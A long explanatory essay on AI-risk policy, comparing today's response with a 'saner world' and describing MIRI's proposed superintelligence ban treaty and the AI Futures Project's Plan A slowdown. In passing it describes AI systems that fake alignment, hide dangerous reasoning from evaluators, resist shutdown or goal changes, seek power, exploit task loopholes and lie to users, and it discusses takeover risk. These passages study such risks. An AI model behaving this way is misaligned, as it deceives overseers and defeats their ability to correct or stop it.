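# What an adequate response to AI risk would look like

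## What it means to compare the world with a saner one

Some AI researchers, and several heads of the companies that build AI, think the technology could lead to human extinction or to humanity losing control of its future. In much of the debate about what to do, people compare the actual response with how a more competent world would handle the danger. They often call that world "a sane world" in essays, policy proposals and passing remarks, though they don't always mean the same thing by it.

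Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, made a well-known comparison of this kind in March 2023. Microsoft had recently added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." In a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote, "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane world." He thought Nadella's remark showed an "overwhelming gap" between how seriously people were taking the problem and how seriously they should have been taking it for thirty years.

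Yudkowsky imagines how the head of a large technology firm would talk in a world that understood the danger, and treats the difference from how Nadella talks as evidence that the actual world does not understand it. This inference assumes that the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes, which Nadella's words cannot show. Somebody who thinks of AI as an ordinary product will hear the taunt as ordinary commercial rivalry. The comparison therefore shows, at most, how badly people are behaving if the risk is real. The *TIME* essay also makes a comparison that requires less imagination, because it relies on existing standards that anyone can look up. Yudkowsky writes that if regulators held the field to the engineering standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, they would shut the field down tomorrow.

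People also use the phrase much more mildly, in ways that don't require believing that everyone is about to die. The cryptographer Wei Dai once discussed with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, how people could go on working out what they want from the future while competing for power and resources. Rival parties might, for example, agree not to race ahead or manipulate each other. Dai remarked that in a sane civilization, a great many people would already be working out how to write and enforce such agreements, and what should count as manipulation, but estimated that the actual number was "approximately zero". Another participant was more optimistic overall and gave these problems a lower priority, but agreed that they were "surprisingly neglected".

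Developers make the comparison too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes it from a film scene about asking an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. He finds it "deeply unclear" whether human institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

### Why some people expect a catastrophe

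The fear is mostly about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. Developers build AI systems by training large neural networks with compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. A system's behaviour comes from this training, and nobody specifies it directly. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

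A developer can write down the rules and goals it wants and train a model to follow them, but according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the developer cannot check whether the training worked. It can only observe that the model seems to be following the rules so far. A model that values honesty would look the same in the tests as one that has learned to be honest only about what its evaluators can check. The two might behave differently later, in a situation the tests did not cover.

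Rapid AI progress would make this worse. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues express this as a multiplier on research progress. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half's worth of improvements to its training methods in one week. If human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. That pace could not last, but if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AI researchers would reach the same point after 18 to 37 days, having cut the cost by a factor of between 32 and about 1,000. A government that needs a year to pass a law would not be able to respond in time.

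In the 2022 MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives a reason why fast, unchecked AI development would be fatal. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) Engineers normally learn from their mistakes, but nobody would survive to learn from a serious mistake with an AI capable of killing everyone. Its makers therefore have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. Practice on weaker systems is of limited help because some faults appear only at high ability. For example, a system has to be fairly clever before it can pretend to be aligned. The leading developer can't solve the problem by holding back either. Yudkowsky guesses that five others would be able to do the same damage within about two years.

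Critics dispute every step of this argument. The claim about the first critical try probably matters most for policy. If dangerous systems arrive gradually and their early failures are survivable, people can learn from those failures, and a competent world might reasonably keep building while it learns.

### Forecast, recommendation and benchmark

*AI 2027* is a forecast, a claim about what will happen. It describes a race to superintelligence with two possible endings and states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In July 2026 the group that wrote it, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation, a claim about what somebody ought to do from here. *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, a verified slowdown between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until about 2040, and presents it as "what we think should happen, not what will happen".

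A benchmark, in this report, is a description of a better response to AI risk, against which the actual response can be measured. (It is unrelated to the benchmarks that machine-learning researchers use to test a model's ability.) Unlike a recommendation, a benchmark doesn't have to start from where people now stand. One example is the "surviving world" that Yudkowsky sketches in *AGI Ruin*, which had a written plan decades ago. Half the people there who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. When somebody there raises a problem that might kill the whole planet, others reply with a plan for solving it or a reason why it will not arise. None of this is advice, since nobody in 2026 can decide to have started in the 1990s.

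Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown contains all three kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse. The sane world is the benchmark. The recommendation is an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. The forecast is in a note he added two days after publication, where he wrote, "I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted". Critics who object that governments will never agree to a halt are therefore repeating something he had already conceded. Their objection doesn't affect the benchmark, but it may still count against the recommendation if pursuing a hopeless policy uses up effort that could go elsewhere.

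Plan A is harder to classify because it treats countries differently. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in the scenario the United States has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the Americans when it would benefit from doing so. The American half is therefore both a benchmark and advice to Washington, and the Chinese half is closer to a forecast of what China would do if the United States acted this way. A reader can dispute the prediction that China would sign, but doubting that an American president would be so wise only points out a deliberate assumption.

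### Diagnosis, target and blame

People use benchmarks to diagnose a shortfall, set a target or assign blame, and a benchmark that works well for one of these purposes may work poorly for another.

A diagnosis only has to describe a better response clearly and show that the actual response really differs from it. It doesn't have to explain how to get from one to the other. Dai's remark, for example, only identifies work that should exist and that almost nobody is doing.

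A target needs a route, or at least has to be something people could reach. Alexander argues that governments cannot just react to AI, since even a reaction has to aim at something, and few people can picture a good outcome. Plan A is supposed to serve as a "floor", a minimum standard for visions of the future that a better plan would raise. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, gut safety rules to compete with China, or retrain people who lose their jobs, Alexander wants voters to ask whether the politician has any picture of where this leads and whether that picture is as good as Plan A, and to demand better if it is not.

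That seems a useful discipline for anyone who claims to have a full answer, but it suits small measures less well. A job-retraining bill may be worth passing even if it contains no vision of 2040, and passing a modest measure can do more good than proposing an ambitious one that the legislature will reject. The floor is also only as credible as Plan A itself, since falling short of a plan that could not work is no great failing.

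Blame also requires that somebody could have acted better without making a greater sacrifice than one could fairly expect of them. Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay is less accusing on this point than its tone suggests. It reports that many researchers believe they are heading for disaster but carry on because they think others would do so if they quit. Yudkowsky calls this a "stupid state of affairs" and asks the rest of humanity to help the industry out of it. On that account, the world falls far below the benchmark, even though each person's decision to stay may be defensible on its own.

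At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that he replied "I think so" and added that scientific collaboration as AGI came near had always been "my dream". His answer is about what he would do in a better world, and it leaves open what he owes people in this one. That question is part of the larger dispute over whether it is fair to compare the two worlds.

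### Two kinds of pessimist

Two people can both put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and still disagree about how much a better response would help. One might think the chance would still be 75% if the world responded competently, because the problem is too hard for anybody. The other might think it would fall to 10%, because the problem is manageable and people are mishandling it. On the first view, a competent response would remove only five percentage points of risk, while on the second it would remove seventy, so nearly all of the danger comes from how people are behaving.

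In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the most determined response considered and 75% with almost no dedicated effort. (Greenblatt's "Plan A" is a level of effort, and predates the AI Futures Project's document of that name.) These are one person's judgements, and nobody has a way to measure such risks. Still, they put Greenblatt firmly among those who think the risk depends mostly on the response.

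Yudkowsky's position is harder to classify. When somebody in an online discussion in September 2021 asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical difficulties or from social ones, he answered, "Technical difficulties." He said that everyone would still die even if the social situation were vastly better, because a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later. He thought a handful of major governments could not stop it either, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

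The questioner objected that this sounded like a coordination problem, because humanity could not agree to refrain from building the AI. Yudkowsky replied that "relative to remotely plausible levels of future coordination, we have a technical problem." He had not been considering a world with a "collective telepathic hivemind". He had written fiction about a civilization that halted progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but he thought Earth would never do that.

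The word "relative" matters there because the choice of benchmark determines which obstacle looks like the cause, even though the facts are the same. If we compare our world with one that cooperates somewhat better, the obstacle is that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI in the time available, but if we compare it with the world in the fiction, the obstacle is that we keep building one. The choice of benchmark also complicates the pessimist's answer of 75%. A competent world that found alignment too hard would presumably notice and stop, so that answer makes sense only if the imagined world builds superintelligence anyway or cannot prevent everyone from doing so.

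Yudkowsky's later writing moves between these. *AGI Ruin* sets a very low bar for success (if anyone survives, "you solved alignment") and says we are not on course to clear it. But it also says the problem is solvable. Ordinary human science could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and with a textbook from a century ahead the job might take six months. Better worlds would have a better chance, though "a lot of those better worlds will die anyways". By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking for nearly the same coordination he had dismissed in 2021, as a last resort he did not expect anyone to take up. These two positions are more consistent than they seem. In 2021 he had asked what a delay of a few months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end of it. The *TIME* essay suggests that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, and a two-year delay would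 provide only a small part of that time.

### Where the comparison has to be made

Proposals for a better response differ mainly on four points, two of which are pace and international agreement. Pace covers how quickly developers make their models more capable, whether anyone slows them down, and for how long. International agreement matters because a country or company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. A lot therefore depends on whether the United States and China would accept the same limits and could check on each other.

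The third heading is alignment research. Funding is not a very good measure of it, though a tempting one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because the field could not tell real progress from apparent progress. Even readers who find that too harsh may want to know what research the money produced.

The last heading is the conduct of developers while the rest remains unsettled, which includes how they test and secure their models, what they tell the public, and whether they would stop. Nadella's boast belongs here. Hassabis's answer at Davos belongs under three of the headings, because it made his company's conduct, and with it the pace, depend on an agreement that does not exist.

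## The case for stopping work on superintelligence

The best-known advocates of a full stop are at MIRI. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

Proponents of stopping argue that developers have no way of choosing what a superintelligence will aim at, that nobody could correct the first serious mistake, and that therefore no developer should be free to try building one. Each step needs its own defence. For instance, someone could agree that today's methods are poor and still expect developers to improve them along the way.

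### Choosing what an AI will aim at

To finish long and difficult tasks, an AI has to keep working towards an outcome and get around obstacles. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but pursues a win whatever its opponent does. A superintelligence that was equally persistent in the real world would treat an attempt to switch it off or change its goal as an obstacle. Power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal. It could therefore come into conflict with people without feeling any hostility towards them.

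This makes it vital to give the AI the right goal, a task MIRI's researchers divide in two. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would still be safe if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting the chosen goal into the system at all. They consider inner alignment the more basic problem, because training acts on behaviour and gives developers no way to install a particular motive. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, a taste that was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise produce goals that match the developer's intentions only in familiar conditions. Developers who reject systems for showing dangerous patterns of thought may only teach later systems to hide such thoughts.

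Present-day systems provide some evidence for this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing material that the developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. (Scher and colleagues work on MIRI's technical governance team.)

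These failures show that control is unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that a superintelligence's goals would be almost unrelated to the intended ones. Unlike evolution, developers can choose training data, test models and retrain them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "unproven". That seems fair, although a case for stopping does not need anything close to proof.

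### Only one real attempt

Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a first critical try in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence), mainly to answer people who say developers will get plenty of practice on weaker systems. He begins with Viking 1, a probe NASA landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that nobody could repair it there, so they built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, which overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

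An error destroyed the engineers' means of recovering from errors. Yudkowsky thinks plans for correcting a superintelligence, or for having several superintelligences restrain each other, have the same weakness. These plans may make disaster less likely, but if they fail badly, there is no second attempt.

He adds that tests on weaker AI leave out the most important condition, because a system that is safe to test has no chance of succeeding if it turns on people. He compares this to trusting somebody with a billion dollars after seeing how they handled ten dollars, which an honest person and a patient thief might both return.

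Yudkowsky complains that critics take this to mean that earlier AIs can teach us nothing. One reader replied that the critics mostly accept that there is a first critical try, but disagree with him about how much will carry over to it from earlier AIs. If a fault appears early, researchers can study it in systems that are still weak. If it appears late, they may be able to get a lot of useful safety work from AIs that don't yet have it. The reader thought this was a question of degree that the essay's arguments could not settle.

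That objection seems right but incomplete. Space probes often work, partly because engineers test them on the ground. But Yudkowsky observes that NASA understood the physics of its probes far better than anyone understands the inside of a neural network, which is at least a rough reason to expect testing to work less well for AI.

### From a dangerous technology to a ban

Most dangerous industries are regulated rather than banned, and Scher and colleagues agree that a ban is not usually the best answer to a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because regulators, like developers, don't know how to align it. A licensing body would therefore have no reliable test to apply.

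Scher and colleagues also argue for a halt using much lower odds of catastrophe than MIRI's leaders give. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think 10% is already unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate the nuclear industry and other fields to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. A reader can therefore reject the figure of 90% and still favour a halt, provided it would remove much of the danger without creating new dangers as bad.

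One argument for stopping now, rather than waiting for clearer signs of danger, is that nobody can reliably predict when an AI in development will acquire a dangerous ability, and after that it is harder to stop. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre is training a new model, but if a model that could do serious harm already existed, they would have to monitor everything people did with it.

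Support for a ban extends well beyond MIRI. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues report, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Signatories did not have to believe that extinction was likely. Someone who thought the technical problem was nearly solved could still sign because the public had never agreed to the project.

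### Why Yudkowsky wants a law

Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) argues that nothing short of a worldwide law would change the outcome much. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would join other companies, which would buy the chips Google no longer wanted. It also argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of humanity. An AI system built in an Icelandic data centre could kill people in a city that has banned data centres. Yudkowsky raised this objection when the people behind a proposed American moratorium on new data centres asked for his opinion, and they later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

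Yudkowsky rejects private violence. Attacking a researcher or a company would be wrong, and it wouldn't stop AI development, because others would carry on and the public would turn against the cause. Law also rests on force, but people can know the rules in advance and avoid that force by following them. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided".

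This is the context for the most notorious sentence in his *TIME* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, which asked governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Some opponents have quoted him as calling for people to bomb data centres. He says he meant a last resort for states defending a ban already in force, after diplomacy had failed, and that he spelled it out because countries have blundered into wars by misjudging what others would fight over. He would apply it even to North Korea. He doubts North Korea would retaliate with its nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk.

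The weak point in this argument is the claim that partial measures achieve almost nothing. A worldwide treaty would take time to negotiate, so even a delay of a few months could be worthwhile if people used it to work on the treaty.

### What a prohibition would contain

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. Members would agree not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. The full text of *An International Agreement* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows when AI would become that capable, members would also have to stop work that brings it materially closer.

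Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI models can do, but nobody can predict what a new model will be capable of. They propose limiting training compute instead, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a training run uses.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring, and approved methods only |
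| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in the middle band, in writing and on site. The coalition could make exceptions for work it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so developers would have to go back to smaller runs than some they had completed by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

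**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared and monitored facility. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small unmonitored cluster would be impractical.

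The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and it could cap yearly production so that no country built up a stockpile. At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results matched. If they could not work out what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Governments would ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The same rules would cover training methods that could escape monitoring and the design of better AI chips. To enforce them, governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably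 critical.

Under the draft, countries could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block one on its own soil. Other countries would then have to rely on the inspectors already at declared sites and on their own intelligence services, which they are expected to use anyway. The draft would also give whistleblowers legal protection and asylum.

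**Enforcement.** Members would normally begin with sanctions and other pressure. As a last resort they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a facility. A government that did this would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

The ban would have no set end date. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting to lift it until there is an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. These conditions cover the scientific half of the October 2025 statement but not its requirement of public consent.

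Proponents of a treaty to stop this work acknowledge that it would have major drawbacks. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. They think a race to build superintelligence would carry an even greater risk of abuse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of one. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full treaty.

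### What the time would be for

A halt only postpones the problem unless people use the time well. Scher and colleagues want it mainly for alignment research. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they would prepare for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Governments could also use the time to work out how to prevent mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of power.

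Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly, and people may have no good reason to trust the answers of later systems that are.

Another proposal is to make people smarter. It came up repeatedly in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One reader asked why Plan S, the group's short scenario for a full shutdown, left out human intelligence enhancement. The reader thought alignment might be as far beyond us as a moon landing was beyond the ancient Greeks. If everyone were much less intelligent, the reader argued, nobody would be discussing the dangers of superintelligence, so a much smarter population might see options that we can't.

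The scenario's author, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, had doubts about enhancing human intelligence. A world could become better prepared in other ways, such as better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors, or rules that make developers prove their systems safe. Cleverer people might also race to superintelligence and get there sooner. He noted that many of the people building it at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent. The reader replied that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the few who raced.

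Timing may be the bigger difficulty. The reader had in mind raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, which would take an average person to about 145. Kokotajlo thought this almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even under a strict ban on AI. A smaller group could be enhanced sooner, but that would still take a long time. A participant who works on enhancement said that editing the genes of embryos would quite likely become possible within a couple of decades, and that their own earlier proposal for editing adult brains had been far too optimistic. Children born in the 2040s would not be doing research until the 2060s. Enhancement would therefore be a reason for a long halt, but the halt would have to last about forty years to benefit from it.

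### Would a long halt hold?

The AI Futures Project thinks Plan S, a shutdown, might be better than its own Plan A, a verified slowdown. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the group doesn't recommend Plan S because it considers a shutdown unstable and hard to win support for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group believes people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it. If a halt collapsed after ten years, the race could restart with little to show for the delay. Under Plan A, researchers would at least have spent those years working with increasingly capable AI.

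One reply is to make AI development slow to restart. A reader of the announcement proposed that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines used in those factories. Rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would then take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to revive the agreement. The reader also thought officials would be better at controlling factories than ideas.

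One of the plan's authors answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about cheating. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little if the world were full of monitored data centres, but if the world had given up advanced chips, the project might improve its methods for ten years and get close to superintelligence while no one else made progress. The reader thought that spies would probably find such a project and that most of its chips would fail after about five years.

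Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed but decided against it, because they think governments can track them and because people would lose the benefits of using them. This leaves their draft more exposed to the objection, since a country that left the treaty would still have its data centres and could start a large training run quickly. They accept that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to, and that leaders might one day have to choose between keeping to it and racing a secret project that had ignored it. Even a temporary halt would delay the danger, but the objection counts heavily against plans whose benefits arrive only after several decades.

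### Chip limits and published ideas

Better algorithms could defeat a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty was signed would need less than 10²² a little over four years later. Somebody could then train a model as capable as those the treaty had banned in about a week, using a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, and Google's researchers published it openly.

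For this reason the draft forbids publishing or teaching prohibited research as well as doing it. A critic of Plan A in the same discussion wanted that plan to include similar limits, with security clearances for AI researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced results. One American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

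The AI Futures Project wants almost the opposite. Plan A would require developers to publish their algorithms, which would leave them less reason to invest in finding new ones. Kokotajlo replied to the critic that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the developers' safety claims, but he was open to restrictions if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. Another reader objected that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn of any breakthrough and each could secretly use it.

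Plan A does not rely on openness alone. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, has reportedly conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another disagreement is about how much algorithms matter without large computers. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, limits on chips would slow algorithmic progress too, and there would be less need for secrecy. But if small teams can make the important discoveries on ordinary hardware, a treaty without research limits would fail within years, and even one with them would be very difficult to enforce.

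### Soares on Plan A

In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares calls Plan A, the slower alternative, "the best concrete vision of a positive future I've ever seen spelled out", but he doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people who worked on alignment with AI's help would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be more inclined to continue than to accept this.

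But trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". That would take unusual competence and luck, so he says only that trying Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal".

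## The case for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed account yet of a better response to AI risk. It is a 90-page, year-by-year story covering 2027 to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as chip tracking and economics. Hamamoto (2026) explains in *What Is AI 2040?* that the group wrote its policy proposal as a story because it thinks most AI proposals turn out not to work when somebody tries to describe in plausible detail how they would succeed. The group wanted to test its own proposal this way. Thomas Larsen led the project, and Kokotajlo contributed many of the main ideas.

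In the story, AI companies are on course to automate their own research in 2030 and reach superintelligence within about a year. The authors want to spread that last stage over many years because they doubt anyone could make it safe at the speed of a race. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says three months would be nowhere near enough, even with help from expert-level AIs, partly because tests cannot reveal every fault. He also expects developers would have to stop several times and redo some training runs with a different design, and these delays would add up. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers working alone.

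### Four principles

The countries that join the agreement form a body called the Consortium, which adopts four principles in 2030.

The first is to buy time. Members may not let automated research set off an intelligence explosion, and they slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety.

The second is total research transparency. Developers would publish almost everything about how they train their models, including code, designs and experimental results. Kokotajlo told Axios that this meant "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Customers' conversations with the models would stay private.

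The third is to spread AI widely, so that dozens of companies in many countries reach a similar level and nobody controls an army of AIs that others cannot match. Kokotajlo thinks a slower pace and published research would largely achieve this by themselves, since the leaders could neither race ahead nor keep their methods secret.

The fourth is to keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the world should return to roughly where it stood before the deal, which means destroying the data centres built since. The Consortium also tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a leaked algorithm, unlike a data centre, cannot be shut down.

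Transparency and reversibility conflict here, because nobody can unpublish a training method once a developer has published it. The authors accept this because they think algorithms would spread anyway, and they rely on rules about large computers to stop people from using dangerous algorithms.

### Finding and moving the chips

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to be safe for each even if the other tries to cheat. Its proponents think this is possible because training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide or copy than software.

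Controlling new chips is the easy part, because only a few companies design them, only a few factories make them, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines that the most advanced factories need. The two governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check.

Existing chips take longer to inventory. In 2029, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about $100 million worth of AI chips, declare them. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) Within a year, the inventory covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute. Inspectors can easily find the largest data centres, some of which use a whole power plant's electricity, and they use sales records to find most of the rest. During that year, nobody may start a new training run, but people can keep using existing models.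 Each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that they are not training new models.

Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the group estimates governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario is slightly more optimistic. As Hamamoto reports, sales records miss about 1% of compute, and analysts find half of that by studying satellite images. The governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

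Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, which Alexander calls "whitesites", where the other side's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to prepare. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview by 80,000 Hours, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The cost is therefore unlikely to prevent a deal.

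The technical and political difficulties are larger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to check some kinds of AI agreement, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Plan A avoids much of this difficulty at first by concentrating on data centres, but faces it in the 2030s, when the members also monitor each other's robots.

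### Why China might agree

In the scenario, Chinese leaders already worry about job losses, social disruption and losing control of AI. They also fear what the United States might do if it reached superintelligence first. Because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position.

A critic on the forum LessWrong disputes this in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and doubts that it will grow or that Chinese leaders would see a larger lead as a mortal threat. China already leads in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and many other technologies. Confident and rising, China might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a danger it doesn't believe in.

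Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign a deal but the United States would have more, since whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want one. This answers only part of the objection, which is partly about what Chinese leaders would believe. If each country expected to win, both would refuse to sign.

In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious American regulation, but the group has since changed its mind about the order. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests slowing American companies first. This would also slow China, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and may steal American algorithms. One option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Another is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least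 nine months earlier. The paper describes these ideas as less polished than the scenario, but the United States could adopt them without waiting for China.

### From a rising ceiling to a handover

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling, a limit on how capable models may be. The United States and China raise the ceiling together, as fast as they think is safe. Existing companies keep building and selling AI, and other countries join the agreement in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. By 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's compute, China has 20% and everyone else has 45%.

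Life during this slowdown would change faster than it ever has. In the current version of the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with the usual 3% or so, and 80,000 Hours puts growth at about 85% for 2032–33. The members cap growth at one doubling a year, partly to keep any country from getting far ahead of the others. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would increase more than ninefold in ten years.

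In the scenario, most people lose their jobs. According to 80,000 Hours, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Hamamoto, who read a later version, reports that the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. The scenario has been revised several times, which may explain the difference. Companies pay for permits to run chips and robots, and the government passes most of the money on to American adults as a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $45,000 a year in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035, in 2025 dollars. People elsewhere get far less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the scenario describes as a concession to political reality.

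James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in one year. Plan A is unsure of the exact numbers and confident only that AI will transform the economy. Its argument about safety would still hold if growth were much slower, but its political appeal might not. Alexander tells people who want fast progress that they would get more of it under Plan A than they now expect, such as a cure for cancer by 2035 instead of 2050.

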